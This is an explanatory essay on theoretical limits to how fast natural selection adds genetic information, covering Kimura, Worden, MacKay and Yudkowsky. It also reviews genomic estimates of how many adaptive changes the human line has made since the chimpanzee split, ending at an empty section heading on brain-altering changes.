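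Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how improbable a genome would be if chance alone had produced it. He showed that selection adds information at a rate proportional to Haldane's cost. In a haploid population, the two differ only in the base of the logarithm. If a variant starts at frequency *p*₀, the cost of fixing it is −ln(*p*₀) and the information gained is −log₂(*p*₀) bits. Fixing a variant that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 therefore has a cost of 9.2 and adds 13.3 bits. This is more than the 2 bits needed to specify one of the four bases, because it measures how unlikely it was that this one copy out of 10,000 would take over by luck.

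By the same conversion, Haldane's 10% allows 0.14 bits per generation. Kimura used a cost of 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained roughly 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. At 0.29 bits per generation, the human line would have gained about 86,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, since the split.

Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 by measuring information in bodies and behaviour instead of DNA. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022), a postscript to that paper, explains the measure with eye colour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights around the average also counts as one bit. If couples have *N* offspring on average, Worden's limit is log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four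 children and 1.3 for five. All traits share this total, so a single organ such as the brain would typically gain only a small fraction of a bit per generation.

The limit applies to long-run averages, and Worden describes a short-term exception. If a mole's genes for eyes are switched off but intact, its descendants could recover complete eyes in a few generations.

### How sex raises the speed limit

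In 1999 the Cambridge physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer with a simple model. In it, a genome has *G* sites, each in a good or a bad state, and an animal's fitness is its number of good sites. Each generation, the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

Suppose the sites start at random. The average animal has *G*/2 good sites, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Removing the bottom half raises the average by 0.8 of a standard deviation, or about 0.4√*G*. With *G* = 10⁸, selection adds 4,000 good sites to the average genome in one generation.

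Without sex, this can't continue. The offspring are copies of the survivors, who have only 36% of the whole population's variance in fitness. Further selection soon uses up the rest. The population then has to wait for new mutations, and its gain falls to about one bit per generation.

Sex restores the variance. Two survivors with equal scores typically differ at about half of all sites, and at each of these a child has an even chance of inheriting the good version. This random inheritance alone gives the children of one couple a variance of *G*/8, half of what the whole population started with. Differences between families add a little more, so the variance settles at about 61% of its original level. The gain is then about 0.31√*G* per generation, or 3,100 sites for *G* = 10⁸, and it declines only as bad versions become scarce.

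The one-bit argument fails for sexual animals because each has two parents, four grandparents and so on, all of whom survived selection, and its genome combines the results of these many separate tests. An asexual animal has only one ancestor in each past generation, so selection has tested its line once per generation. In their review *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, de Vladar and Barton (2011) also conclude that Kimura's link between Haldane's cost and information holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination.

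### Is MacKay's model too generous?

At MacKay's rate, a random genome of 10⁸ sites would become perfect in about 25,000 generations, less than a tenth of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. No real animal evolves like that, so the model must leave out something important.

Worden blames MacKay's result on the assumption that the benefits of good sites add up. Every enzyme in the Krebs cycle, a loop of reactions that gives cells energy, has to work, and one failure can ruin the whole cycle. Worden therefore says fitness is "at the very least" a product of the separate effects. But in MacKay's model the animals are ranked by fitness and the top half survive, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of its factors' logarithms. Multiplying the effects therefore changes MacKay's result only where a single bad version of a site is close to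 fatal.

Worden's point about proteins is stronger. Whether a protein folds into a working shape depends on its whole sequence, so selection can't build an enzyme by correcting one base at a time in any order. MacKay assumed only that small changes to a genome combine roughly linearly. That is reasonable near a genome that already works, but he started from a random genome, which is far from working. His model probably describes the tuning of an existing organ much better than the origin of a new one.

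Interactions between genes may matter less for tuning than Worden thinks. Barton (2017), in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*, reviewed evidence on the strength of selection and suggested that a substantial amount of adaptation may come from variants so weakly selected that chance affects them about as much as selection does. Barton points out that the standard theory of polygenic traits still works in that case, even when the genes interact.

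Worden also gives an example to show how slow evolution must be. Suppose a fish needs 40 bits of new design for an organ that detects electric fields, and the organ raises its fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits at once is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread from one fish in 16 to half the population. The ten stages therefore take 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden writes that he can't think of any mechanism by which sex would speed this up.

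If the stages are independent, ten variants can spread at the same time and recombination can bring them together in the same descendants, so all ten need only about 130 generations. Other traits can evolve meanwhile. Worden's figure is right if each stage is useless until the previous one is common, which Yudkowsky calls serial depth.

Two simpler assumptions inflate MacKay's figure. He leaves out luck and starts with an enormous supply of variation. If genes explained only 1% of the variance in who survives, the gain would be a tenth as large. Two genomes in MacKay's starting population differ at half their sites, but two human genomes differ at only about one base in a thousand. Starting with human levels of variation reduces the gain by a further factor of 22. Together, these corrections cut the gain from 3,100 sites per generation to about 14. New harmful mutations would cancel roughly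 one of the 14. Selection could sustain this rate only briefly, because it would use up the existing variation and then depend on new mutations. This rough estimate suggests that a human-like population can gain more than one bit per generation, but nowhere near thousands.

### A general limit on the gain

MacKay and Worden were partly arguing about different quantities, since MacKay counted good sites in DNA and Worden counted bits of information in traits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure both in the same way, by comparing the probability of each outcome under selection with its probability under drift and mutation alone. A DNA site holds no information if all four bases remain equally likely under selection, and 2 bits if selection makes one base certain. The information in a trait can never exceed the information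 in the genome, so any limit on the genome's information also applies to the trait's.

They prove that the gain per generation is at most *kNC*. Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 where selection acts on both parents. *C* is a measure of how much fitness varies:

*C* = Σ *x* *w* log₂ *w*,

where *x* is the share of the population with a given genotype and *w* is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If everyone is equally fit, *C* is zero and selection adds nothing.

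This limit is up to *N* times looser than Kimura's or Worden's, whose derivations left out chance. Selection can guarantee that one new copy among *N* takes over at once only if the copy's bearer is the sole individual to breed. The population then gains log₂ *N* bits at a cost of log₂ *N*, or one bit per unit of cost, as in the older theories. Weak selection is far more efficient because drift already moves the variant's frequency up and down, so selection only has to shift the odds of where it ends up. Most of the cost of strong selection comes from making the variant rise quickly, and that speed adds no information once the variant has fixed.

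Hledík and colleagues illustrate the limit with an effective population of 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03, which gives 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify the equivalent of 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and because changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. Over the 300,000 generations of the human line, the same rate would allow 22.5 megabytes, about 2,000 times the 11 kilobytes that Kimura's rate gives. Because this range is so wide, we can't use the speed limit to work out how many changes went into the brain.

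### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Selection also has to protect useful DNA, because copying errors damage it in every generation. Biologists since Haldane have argued that this limits how much functional DNA a species can have. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* was Yudkowsky's attempt to put a number on this limit.

His starting point was a rule known as "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors add them, and each removal takes one death or one failure to reproduce. This holds even for mild mutations: one that kills one bearer in 10,000 will pass through about 10,000 people before it causes a death. Maintaining a base that hardly matters therefore takes as many deaths as maintaining a vital one.

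If half of all offspring die, there is one death for each survivor, which is enough to remove about one new harmful mutation per survivor. With one copying error per 100 million bases, a genome could then have at most 100 million bases that matter, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base. Yudkowsky thought that animals had reached this limit within 100 million generations of the first multicellular life, and that newer adaptations had since replaced older ones instead of adding to them. The Human Genome Project's count of at most about 25,000 genes seemed to support him, since that many would easily fit in 25 megabytes.

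Then he tested the calculation with a short computer program. Each couple in the simulated population had four children, and the fitter half survived. The program did not reproduce the bound. Wei Dai, a reader of the blog, rewrote it in a faster language and found that the amount of DNA that selection could maintain was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate allowed four times as much functional DNA, whereas Yudkowsky's reasoning implied twice as much.

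A summary of the discussion on the LessWrong Wiki explains the error. Even if each mutation eventually leads to one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the animals that die tend to be those with the most. If the average animal has *M* harmful mutations and mating is random, the standard deviation of the number per animal is about √*M*. Eliminating the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by roughly √*M*, so selection can offset about √*M* new mutations per generation. A genome of *L* functional bases with error rate *μ* per base gains *Lμ* new mutations per generation. Since *M* can be at most some fixed fraction of *L*, selection can offset at most about a constant multiple of √*L* of them, so the largest sustainable *L* is proportional to 1/*μ*².

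The difference is large at human mutation rates. If all 3 billion bases mattered and each child had 60 new harmful mutations, the original rule would require 60 deaths per survivor. With perfect selection against the worse half, one death per survivor would be enough, and the population would settle at several thousand harmful mutations per person. De Vladar and Barton draw the same contrast in their review, where the maximum is about 1/*μ* sites for asexual species and up to 1/*μ*² with free recombination.

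The inverse-square rule is an extreme case because it assumes perfect selection, which doesn't exist in nature, but the bound also fails under gentler assumptions. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each of 1,000 unlinked sites multiplied fitness by 1.01 when it was in the good state, with no cutoff for survival. In a population of only 40, selection raised the average frequency of the good version from one-half to about two-thirds. This maintained 88 bits of information, although the standard deviation of fitness was only 4%.

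Their theory also shows that Yudkowsky's number is about right when selection removes each harmful mutation as soon as it arises. One unit of cost then maintains ln(2)/*μ* bits, which at his error rate is about 70 million, close to his 10⁸. Under weak selection, the same cost maintains up to about *N*/*μ* bits, where *N* is the effective population size. With a population of 10,000 and the same error rate, that is a trillion bits, far more than the 6 billion the human genome can hold. Linkage, strong selection at some sites, and interactions between genes would all reduce what a real population can maintain.

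In an addendum, Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation and asked readers to cite only the biologist George Williams's earlier arguments and the Genome Project's gene count. He kept the broader view that evolution gains roughly one bit per generation, arguing that nobody sees species gaining thousands. He also saw no reason to think a dog is more complex than a dinosaur. These are reasonable impressions, not measurements of bits. Selection can add information at hundreds of sites that affect a polygenic trait without producing a visibly new feature, so the slow appearance of new organs is weak evidence about the total gained.

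### How much of the genome can be functional?

Biologists have used the same reasoning about harmful mutations to argue that most human DNA is junk. *The Case for Junk DNA* describes the older version of this argument. A child has 70 to 150 new mutations, and if a population can tolerate only about one harmful mutation per child, at most about 1% of the genome can depend on its exact sequence. Later models raised the tolerable number to between 2 and 10, and the limit to about 10% of the genome.

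*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) rejects such ceilings. In 2017 Dan Graur had calculated how many children people would need by comparing the average person with someone free of harmful mutations. Ewens's objection to Haldane, that the ideal individual doesn't exist, applies here too. If 5% of the genome is functional and each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the chance that a given person has none is about e^(−320). Galeota-Sprung and colleagues instead calculated how fit the fittest person likely to exist among a billion would be, with average fitness set at 1.

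| Functional share of genome | Best likely person, *s* = 0.1% | Best likely person, *s* = 1% | Person with no harmful mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 24 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 4.1 | 8.9 million |
| 100% | 1.9 | 7.4 | 79 trillion |

In a stable population, an individual with a fitness of 1.9 has about four children, and one with a fitness of 7.4 has about 15. Harmful mutations therefore don't firmly limit how much DNA can be functional unless their typical effect is large.

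Most of the genome may still be junk for other reasons. Comparisons with related species suggest that selection protects 3% to 15% of it. Half to two-thirds of it is disabled transposable elements, stretches of DNA that once copied themselves around the genome. The ENCODE project, a large survey of the genome, arrived at its much-quoted figure of 80% by counting any base with detectable biochemical activity, whether or not changing it would do harm. At 2 bits per base, 3% to 15% of 3 billion bases is 22 to 112 megabytes. Yudkowsky's figure is at the low end of that range, although his derivation was wrong.

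### When protected DNA holds little information

Even this range assumes that a protected base holds 2 bits of information put there by selection. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) begins with a similar count, in which 7% of a 700-megabyte genome comes to 49 megabytes, as much text as about 80 books. It then shows that such a count can be wildly wrong if genes interact strongly.

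Their example is the *NK* model, a standard way to study epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on the other variants present. A population starts with a random genome and fixes one beneficial mutation after another until every possible single mutation would be harmful. Without epistasis, selection reaches the best possible genome after changing about three-quarters of the bases. With the greatest possible epistasis, where every site affects every other, the population stops after about ln(3*L* − 1) changes. For a bacterium with *L* = 5 million bases, that is about 17 changes.

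Both populations end with a genome in which any change is harmful, so counting protected bases gives 10 million bits for each. In the second, selection did not write the vast majority of those bases. They are random, and became indispensable only because the rest of the genome works with them. Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows quite where, so 49 megabytes could far overestimate what selection wrote.

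It could also miss information about polygenic traits. Hledík and colleagues point out that regions with no detectable selection may together hold a good deal of it, with each site contributing a small fraction of a bit. They also expect protected regions to hold less than 2 bits per base, since other sequences would often have worked equally well.

### A short genome and a brain that learns

The safest upper limit is the size of the whole human genome, about 700 megabytes, which doesn't depend on any theory of selection. Even if every base were devoted to the brain, the genome would hold less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. That is too little to list their connections, so the genome must instead supply rules for how cells divide, migrate and connect, and for how connections change with experience.

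Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion under his post, arguing that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit within his 25 megabytes, but that the brain's complexity keeps growing after birth. That bound no longer holds, which makes the figure less firm but doesn't affect the reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to a different step. He imagined a program in which most of the code arises at random or follows from other code, and the programmer can choose only a limited number of bits. Nearly every line of the finished program might still do something, and nobody could tell from it which bits the programmer had chosen. A brain's design could likewise contain far more working detail than selection specified.

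A short description can also be hard to find. If a design needs 100 particular bits, about as much information as 13 characters of text, and gives no benefit until all of them are right, a random search needs around 10³⁰ tries. For engineers as well as for evolution, the difficulty of the search depends much more on whether partial solutions help than on the length of the description.

Worden goes further and concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and mainly have more of the same circuits. He assumes that animal brains gained about a tenth of a bit per generation for 100 million generations, or 10 million bits in total, and the rapid growth of the human brain took only the last two million years. He counts those two million years as 10,000 generations, but at 25 years each they are 80,000, or 0.08% of the total. Even if the human line gained information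 ten times as fast as usual, that period would have contributed under 1% of the information. The main strength of this comparison is that it doesn't depend on the absolute speed limit. But it assumes that old information stays in place. If newer adaptations mostly replaced older ones, as Yudkowsky believed, recent changes would make up a larger share of the present design.

Worden also uses bits to reject a proposal by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues about "merge", the operation that lets people build sentences inside sentences. They proposed that merge appeared in a single event within the last 200,000 years. Worden calculates that if merge needed 24 bits of new design, the chance that one of about 8,000 breeding people had it by luck is one in 2,048. But that is the chance in one generation, and over 8,000 generations the event would be expected about four times. Worden adds that fewer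 than 24 bits would be remarkably little for such an important ability.

That last step wrongly assumes that the number of bits indicates the size of the effect. One extra round of division would double the number of cells that produce neurons, and the instruction for it could be very short. Learning increases the effect further without adding bits to the genome. A mutation that kept children attentive to adults for a few more years might also take only a few bits, and none of what the children learned in those years would be written in their DNA.

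## How many adaptive changes has the human line made since it split from chimpanzees?

Theoretical limits on the number of adaptive substitutions in the human line range from about a thousand, at Haldane's rate, to more than a hundred thousand weakly selected ones, by Ewens's method. Genomes allow a more direct estimate, because nearly every substitution left a difference that geneticists can now read. The hard part is distinguishing the substitutions that spread by selection from those that spread by drift.

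*Two-step Process Filters Evolution of Genes of Human and Chimpanzee* (Wu et al., 2007) counts 35 million single-base differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes. About half of these changes happened on the human line. Geneticists identify them by comparing both genomes with that of a third species, such as the orangutan. If the chimpanzee and the orangutan share a base and humans have a different one, the change almost certainly happened on the human line.

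Half of 35 million is 17.5 million, or 58 for every generation since the split. That is more than three times the fastest rate at which Weissman and Barton thought linked sweeps could proceed, but drift can produce it. If each child has 60 new mutations, *N* people add 60*N* per generation, and drift fixes each neutral one with probability 1/(2*N*). A population of any size therefore fixes about 30 neutral mutations per generation, or 9 million over 300,000 generations. Variants that already existed in the common ancestors can account for much of the rest, because the two lines later fixed different ones.

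Only about 50,000 of the 35 million differences change a protein, and about half of those, roughly 25,000, arose on the human line. Most attempts to count adaptations start with protein changes because they can be compared with changes in the same genes that leave the protein unaltered.

### The McDonald–Kreitman test

Each amino acid in a protein corresponds to a group of three DNA bases, called a codon. Several codons can specify the same amino acid, so some mutations in a gene change the protein and others don't. Geneticists call the first kind nonsynonymous and the second synonymous, or silent. Silent mutations are close to neutral, so they show how many changes drift alone would have produced.

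John McDonald and Martin Kreitman used this fact in a 1991 study of a fruit-fly gene. *Adaptive Protein Evolution in Animals and the Effective Population Size Hypothesis* explains their reasoning. If every mutation is either neutral or so harmful that it soon disappears, the variants circulating in a species and the differences it has already fixed come from the same supply of neutral mutations. The ratio of amino-acid changes to silent changes should then be the same in both. Beneficial mutations break this equality because they add permanently to the fixed differences but spread so quickly that a survey of living individuals rarely finds one still spreading.

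In *Uncovering adaptive evolution in the human lineage*, Gayà-Vidal and Albà (2014) applied the test to thousands of human genes. One of them is the gene for taxilin beta, a protein that helps motor nerves regenerate.

| Taxilin beta gene | Amino-acid changes | Silent changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on the human line | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Still varying among people | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

Among living people, the gene has half as many amino-acid variants as silent ones. With one silent change fixed on the human line, drift should have fixed about half an amino-acid change as well. The actual number is 7, an excess of 6.5. Alpha (α), the fraction of substitutions that positive selection drove, is the excess divided by the total, or 6.5/7 = 93%. In general,

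α = 1 − (*D*s × *P*n) / (*D*n × *P*s),

where *D* counts fixed differences, *P* counts variants still circulating, n stands for nonsynonymous and s for silent.

A result based on 14 mutations is fragile. If the human line had fixed three silent changes in this gene instead of one, α would be 79%. Gayà-Vidal and Albà tested the nearly 3,000 genes that had at least four varying sites, and only 26 gave statistically significant results at the usual 5% level. Chance could produce that many, and none remained significant after correction for the number of genes tested. The test is much more informative when researchers add up the counts from thousands of genes, which gives the overall share of changes that were adaptive but doesn't identify them.

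### Why estimates of alpha disagree

When Gayà-Vidal and Albà pooled 8,019 genes, α, the estimated share of amino-acid changes that were adaptive, was −36%. A negative share is impossible, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. Slightly harmful mutations are probably the cause. They can circulate at low frequency for many generations, which inflates the count of amino-acid variants in living people, but few become fixed. The calculation therefore overestimates how many fixed changes came from drift and underestimates how many were adaptive.

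Harmful variants seldom become common, so one remedy is to exclude rare variants. α rose to −14% when only variants with a frequency of at least 15% were included, to −6% with a cutoff of 30%, and to 0.2% with a cutoff of 60%. Another remedy is to plot α against variant frequency and extrapolate the curve to 100%. *Natural Selection and Genetic Diversity in the Butterfly Heliconius melpomene* reports that this method gives 13% for humans and 57% for fruit flies.

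Wu and colleagues arrived at 10.4% to 12.8% by sorting amino-acid changes into many kinds. The kinds that selection removed most often when they were rare also spread most readily once they passed a frequency of about 5%. A drastic change to a protein usually does damage, but when it helps, it tends to help a lot.

Halligan, Oliver and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for Pervasive Adaptive Protein Evolution in Wild Mice*, reviewed earlier work and found that nearly all estimates of α for humans and their close relatives were 13% or lower. They then used a statistical model of harmful mutations to make seven estimates from human data, ranging from −44% to 31%. For one set of genes, α was 13% with silent sites as the neutral standard and 3% with introns, the stretches within a gene that cells cut out before making the protein. The 95% confidence interval for the 13% estimate ran from −18% to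 37%.

The same method gave 57% for wild mice, and population size probably explains most of the gap. Halligan and colleagues estimated an effective size of 580,000 for the mice and 9,300 for humans. In a small population, fewer beneficial mutations arise and drift eliminates more of the weak ones. Drift also fixes some mutations that a larger population would have removed, which lowers α by adding to the total number of fixed changes. Halligan and colleagues estimated that about 20% of new amino-acid mutations in humans are too weakly harmful for selection to remove reliably, compared with 10% in the mice.

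Changes in population size cause a different problem. *Changing Population Size in McDonald–Kreitman Style Analyses* notes that humans and chimpanzees both appear to have had much smaller effective populations since the split than their common ancestors had. Selection was better at removing slightly harmful mutations in the larger early population, so fewer of them became fixed than today's variation would suggest, which makes α look too low. In 2021 Ying Zhen and colleagues corrected for the size of the ancestral population and concluded that selection had fixed at least 20% of the amino-acid differences between humans and a related species. They also inferred that beneficial mutations, taking their frequency and strength together, contribute more in humans than in mice or fruit flies.

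The review *Detecting positive selection in the genome* points out that interactions among harmful mutations can instead inflate α, as can selection on the silent sites, though the latter matters mainly in species with large populations. For humans, the shrinking population is probably the larger bias, and because it lowers α, the estimates above 10% are more likely to be right.

The figure of 0.2% for all genes also conflicts with another result from the same study. Gayà-Vidal and Albà identified 198 genes that had gained amino-acid changes unusually fast on the human line but not on the chimpanzee line, and α was about 40% in these genes. The average gene in their data had two amino-acid changes. Even if the fast genes had only two each, 40% of their changes would be about 160 adaptive changes, whereas 0.2% of all the amino-acid changes in the study is only 39. The genome-wide figure must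 therefore be a net result, in which harmful variants in other genes offset real adaptation in the estimate.

The 40% is probably too high, because choosing genes for their many amino-acid changes also selects those that gained a few extra by luck. As a check, Gayà-Vidal and Albà looked at genes that evolve just as fast but show no special acceleration in humans, and found an α of 16%.

### From a percentage to a count

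Multiplying α by the 25,000 amino-acid changes on the human line gives the number that selection drove.

| Estimate | α | Adaptive protein changes | Generations per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gayà-Vidal and Albà, all genes | 0.2% | 50 | 6,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | 10.4–12.8% | 2,600–3,200 | 94–115 |
| Zhen and colleagues | at least 20% | at least 5,000 | at most 60 |
| Halligan and colleagues, highest estimate | 31% | 7,750 | 39 |

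Wu and colleagues gave their own total as 3,000 to 7,000 adaptive changes for both lines together, or 1,500 to 3,500 for the human line if the two adapted equally fast. The total number of amino-acid changes is uncertain too. Gayà-Vidal and Albà's average of two per gene gives about 40,000 across 20,000 genes, and using that figure would raise every count in the table by 60%.

The most reasonable estimate is that the human line has made a few thousand adaptive protein changes since it split from chimpanzees, though the true number could easily be half or twice that. Three thousand would be three times Haldane's limit but well within Ewens's.

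This total covers the whole body. Viruses alone account for much of it, as the title of *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals* indicates. A human gene can also be under selection for reasons unrelated to what makes humans unusual. *Human and Non-Human Primate Genomes Share Hotspots of Positive Selection* (Enard, Depaulis and Roest Crollius, 2010) examined 70 genes that at least three earlier scans had linked to recent sweeps in humans. It found signs of a sweep in at least two other primates for 22 of them (31%), compared with the 11% expected by chance. The method produces many false positives, but these should fall at random and so weaken the overlap. Some genes seem to be under repeated pressure in every primate, perhaps from infections, and changes in them are weak evidence about language or large brains.

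### Why one important change is hard to find

The oldest way to look for selection on a particular gene is the Ka/Ks ratio, which needs no data on variation within a species. It is the rate of amino-acid changes divided by the rate of silent changes, with each rate measured per site where that kind of change could occur. A gene free of selection has a ratio of about 1. Most genes have a much lower ratio because selection removes harmful changes, and the human average is about 0.25. A ratio clearly above 1 is strong evidence that selection repeatedly favoured new versions of the protein.

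The ratio can rarely detect a single improvement. A typical human gene has about 900 bases where a mutation would alter the protein and 375 where it would be silent. About 0.6% of the genome has changed on the human line, so a gene under no constraint would have accumulated about five amino-acid changes and two silent ones. A normal gene has accumulated one or two amino-acid changes. If one more change transformed the brain, the gene would have two or three, still fewer than the five that drift alone would give an unconstrained gene.

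Branch-site tests improve on this by looking for a small group of codons that changed quickly on one line and slowly elsewhere. They still depend on clustered changes, and the clearest signal is two or more changes within one codon, which rarely happens by chance between species this closely related. Enard and colleagues note that such tests find far fewer selected genes on the human line than scans for recent sweeps do, although the scans cover a much shorter period. The protein-coding sequences tested are also only a small part of the genome.

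### Did chimpanzees adapt more than humans?

In 2007 a team of geneticists applied a branch-site test to 13,888 genes and reported signs of positive selection in 154 genes on the human line and 233 on the chimpanzee line. After a statistical correction that should keep false positives to about 5% of the list, 2 human genes and 59 chimpanzee genes remained. The result surprised many people because chimpanzees have changed much less than humans in body and behaviour.

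One possible explanation is that selection has been more efficient in chimpanzees, which have had a larger effective population than humans for much of the time since the split. *Natural Selection in the Great Apes* (2016) found that, across humans and all the living great apes, selection spread useful mutations and removed harmful ones more effectively in species with larger long-term effective populations.

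Errors in the data can also explain the result. The chimpanzee genome was a rougher draft than the human one, and a run of misread bases looks like the cluster of changes that a branch-site test is designed to find. For *The difficulty of avoiding false positives in genome scans for natural selection* (2009), researchers at Harvard and the Broad Institute reassembled the chimpanzee and macaque genomes, realigned them with the human one, and could recheck 49 of the 59 chimpanzee genes. Only two still showed a significant signal. The researchers suspected that one of these was an error, and the other was no longer significant once they corrected for the number of genes in the original scan. Of the 10 genes they could recheck from a second study, where 13 of 14 selected genes had been on the chimpanzee side, 5 held up.

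They also resequenced ten of the suspicious regions in eight chimpanzees and eight humans. None clearly supported the original signal. In one region the chimpanzee sequence was correct, but some humans had the same version, so it did not distinguish the two species.

This doesn't prove that humans adapted more, or even equally. The team rechecked only the strongest chimpanzee candidates, and the excess might remain among the weaker ones. But in the original study, the ratio of chimpanzee to human positively selected genes had already fallen from 2.57 to 1.51 when the data requirements were tightened, and then to 1.38 with a more complete chimpanzee genome. Human counts are unstable too. Using a similar test on 9,785 genes, Gayà-Vidal and Albà found 241 with signs of selection on the human line, 124 of which passed a correction for multiple testing. We can use lists of positively selected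 genes to choose candidates for study, but not to determine which species adapted more.

### Changes in regulatory DNA

Regulatory DNA controls when, where and how strongly genes are active. A change in it can affect one tissue without affecting others, which makes it a plausible source of changes to the brain. But it is harder to study than protein-coding DNA, because there is no equivalent of the genetic code for working out which mutations matter.

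*Selective Constraints in Experimentally Defined Primate Regulatory Regions* applied the McDonald–Kreitman test to 232 regulatory regions and found an α no different from zero, no matter how many of the rarer variants it excluded. A sweep carries nearby variants with it, which reduces local diversity, and *Pervasive Hitchhiking at Coding and Regulatory Sites in Humans* found signs of this near both regulatory and protein-coding sites. Selection against harmful mutations also reduces nearby diversity, so the pattern can't give a count of adaptations.

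Even if α is near zero, the number of adaptive changes could still be large. Suppose that 5% of the genome is regulatory DNA whose sequence matters, and that selection has blocked half of the changes that drift would otherwise have made there. The human line would then have fixed about 440,000 regulatory changes. If only 1% of these were adaptive, there would be 4,400 adaptive regulatory changes, more than the likely number in proteins. A test on 232 regions is much too small to detect a 1% share. The number of adaptive regulatory changes could plausibly be anything from a few hundred to well over ten thousand. Searches for regions that changed unusually fast in humans find only the most conspicuous cases.

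### Has selection sped up since farming began?

In 2007 the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues argued that human adaptation had accelerated greatly over the past 40,000 years. They inferred many recent selective sweeps from genetic variation among living people. If selection had always worked at that rate, they argued, humans and chimpanzees would differ by an implausibly large number of adaptive substitutions. They attributed the acceleration to population growth, because more new mutations arise in a larger population and useful ones should therefore appear more often.

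But inferences from living people's genomes are unreliable. Migrations, population crashes and rapid growth can leave patterns that resemble sweeps. *Revisiting the false positive rate in detecting recent positive selection* cites a comparison of nine genome scans that together flagged 5,110 places in the human genome. Only 722 (14%) appeared in more than one scan.

Ancient DNA avoids part of this problem because researchers can follow a variant's frequency through time. Until recently, the best such study had found only 21 places in the genome under selection. Akbari and colleagues raised the number to 479 with a much larger sample and a new test of whether a person's date of death helps predict their variants after allowing for ancestry. At a looser threshold, where about half the signals should be real, they found 7,689 places outside the HLA immune region. This implies at least 3,800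 separate episodes of selection in West Eurasia.

Several other processes could have produced false signals. The raw test statistic was nearly five times larger than standard theory predicts without selection, so Akbari and colleagues set their own threshold by checking how often the variants also affect traits in living people. That share rose with the strength of the signal and levelled off at about five times the rate for random variants, which suggested that nearly all signals beyond that point were real. When they allowed for the effects of nearby harmful mutations, the enrichment fell to 2.4 times but levelled off at the same signal strength. Their simulations of migration, of selection against harmful mutations and of selection that holds a trait steady did not produce the pattern. Of 38 places in the genome that earlier studies had reported, 20 failed to replicate, in most cases apparently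 because mixing between populations had produced false signals in the older methods.

The result is also compatible with selection being a minor force in recent human evolution. Akbari and colleagues attribute only about 2% of the change in variant frequencies to sustained selection in one direction, and the rest to migration, drift and fluctuating selection.

The recent rate can't be projected back to the split. At 479 selected variants in 10,000 years, or 400 generations, the human line would have had about 360,000 since the split. If selection had been that dense and steady for even a few tens of thousands of years, living populations should have many fixed differences from one another, but they have only a handful. Akbari and colleagues suggest that selection on a variant often weakens or reverses before the variant fixes, as it did for *TYK2*, and that the changes that came with farming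 may have made the period unusual. Selection on variants that affect immunity and inflammation did intensify in the Bronze Age.

Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, welcomes the study as confirmation of his group's model. The study supports an acceleration, but gives less support to the explanation based on new mutations. In about a third of cases, the favoured variant was the original version and the newer one was becoming rarer. In another third, the favoured mutation was roughly ten times older than a steady sweep would imply. Most of this selection therefore acted on variation that people already carried, which points to changing conditions more than to a larger supply of mutations.

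### What polygenic scores can show about cognition

The variants with the strongest signals of selection mostly affect immunity, blood and inflammation. Akbari and colleagues found no enrichment of these signals among variants that affect mental and neurological traits. Selection could still have acted on the brain, because so many variants affect each of these traits that selection on any one of them would usually be too weak to detect.

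Researchers look for weak selection spread over many variants by using a polygenic score, which adds up the variants a person carries and weights each by its measured effect on a trait in living people. Over 10,000 years in West Eurasia, the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for performance on intelligence tests, 0.63 for years of schooling, and 1.12 for household income. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome before these signals disappeared. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago.

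These figures describe changes in scores, which capture only a small part of the variation in the traits. If a score captured 10% of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 in the score would predict a rise of only about 0.23 in the results, even if every variant had the same effect in a Neolithic village as in a modern city. The score for household income rose the most, but nobody in the Neolithic had a household income, so selection must have favoured something else that the same variants influence. Many of the variants that raise the scores for schooling and test results also lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism.

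Differences in ancestry can also create false trends. When Akbari and colleagues tested height without correcting for ancestry, they found an extremely significant change, which vanished after the correction. The trend for schooling held up when they used variant effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is separate. It also appeared, but only weakly, when they used effects measured by comparing members of the same family, which removes most differences in background. So selection on these variants was probably real, but the trait it favored is unknown. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns against concluding that Europeans evolved to be smarter.

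Akbari and colleagues also tested variants that affect brain volume and found no trend. Their oldest samples are 18,000 years old, and human brains had reached their modern size long before then. David Reich, who led the study, considers the period between one and two million years ago the most important in human evolution, but no human DNA from that time is available for this kind of study.

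## Which genetic changes altered the human brain?

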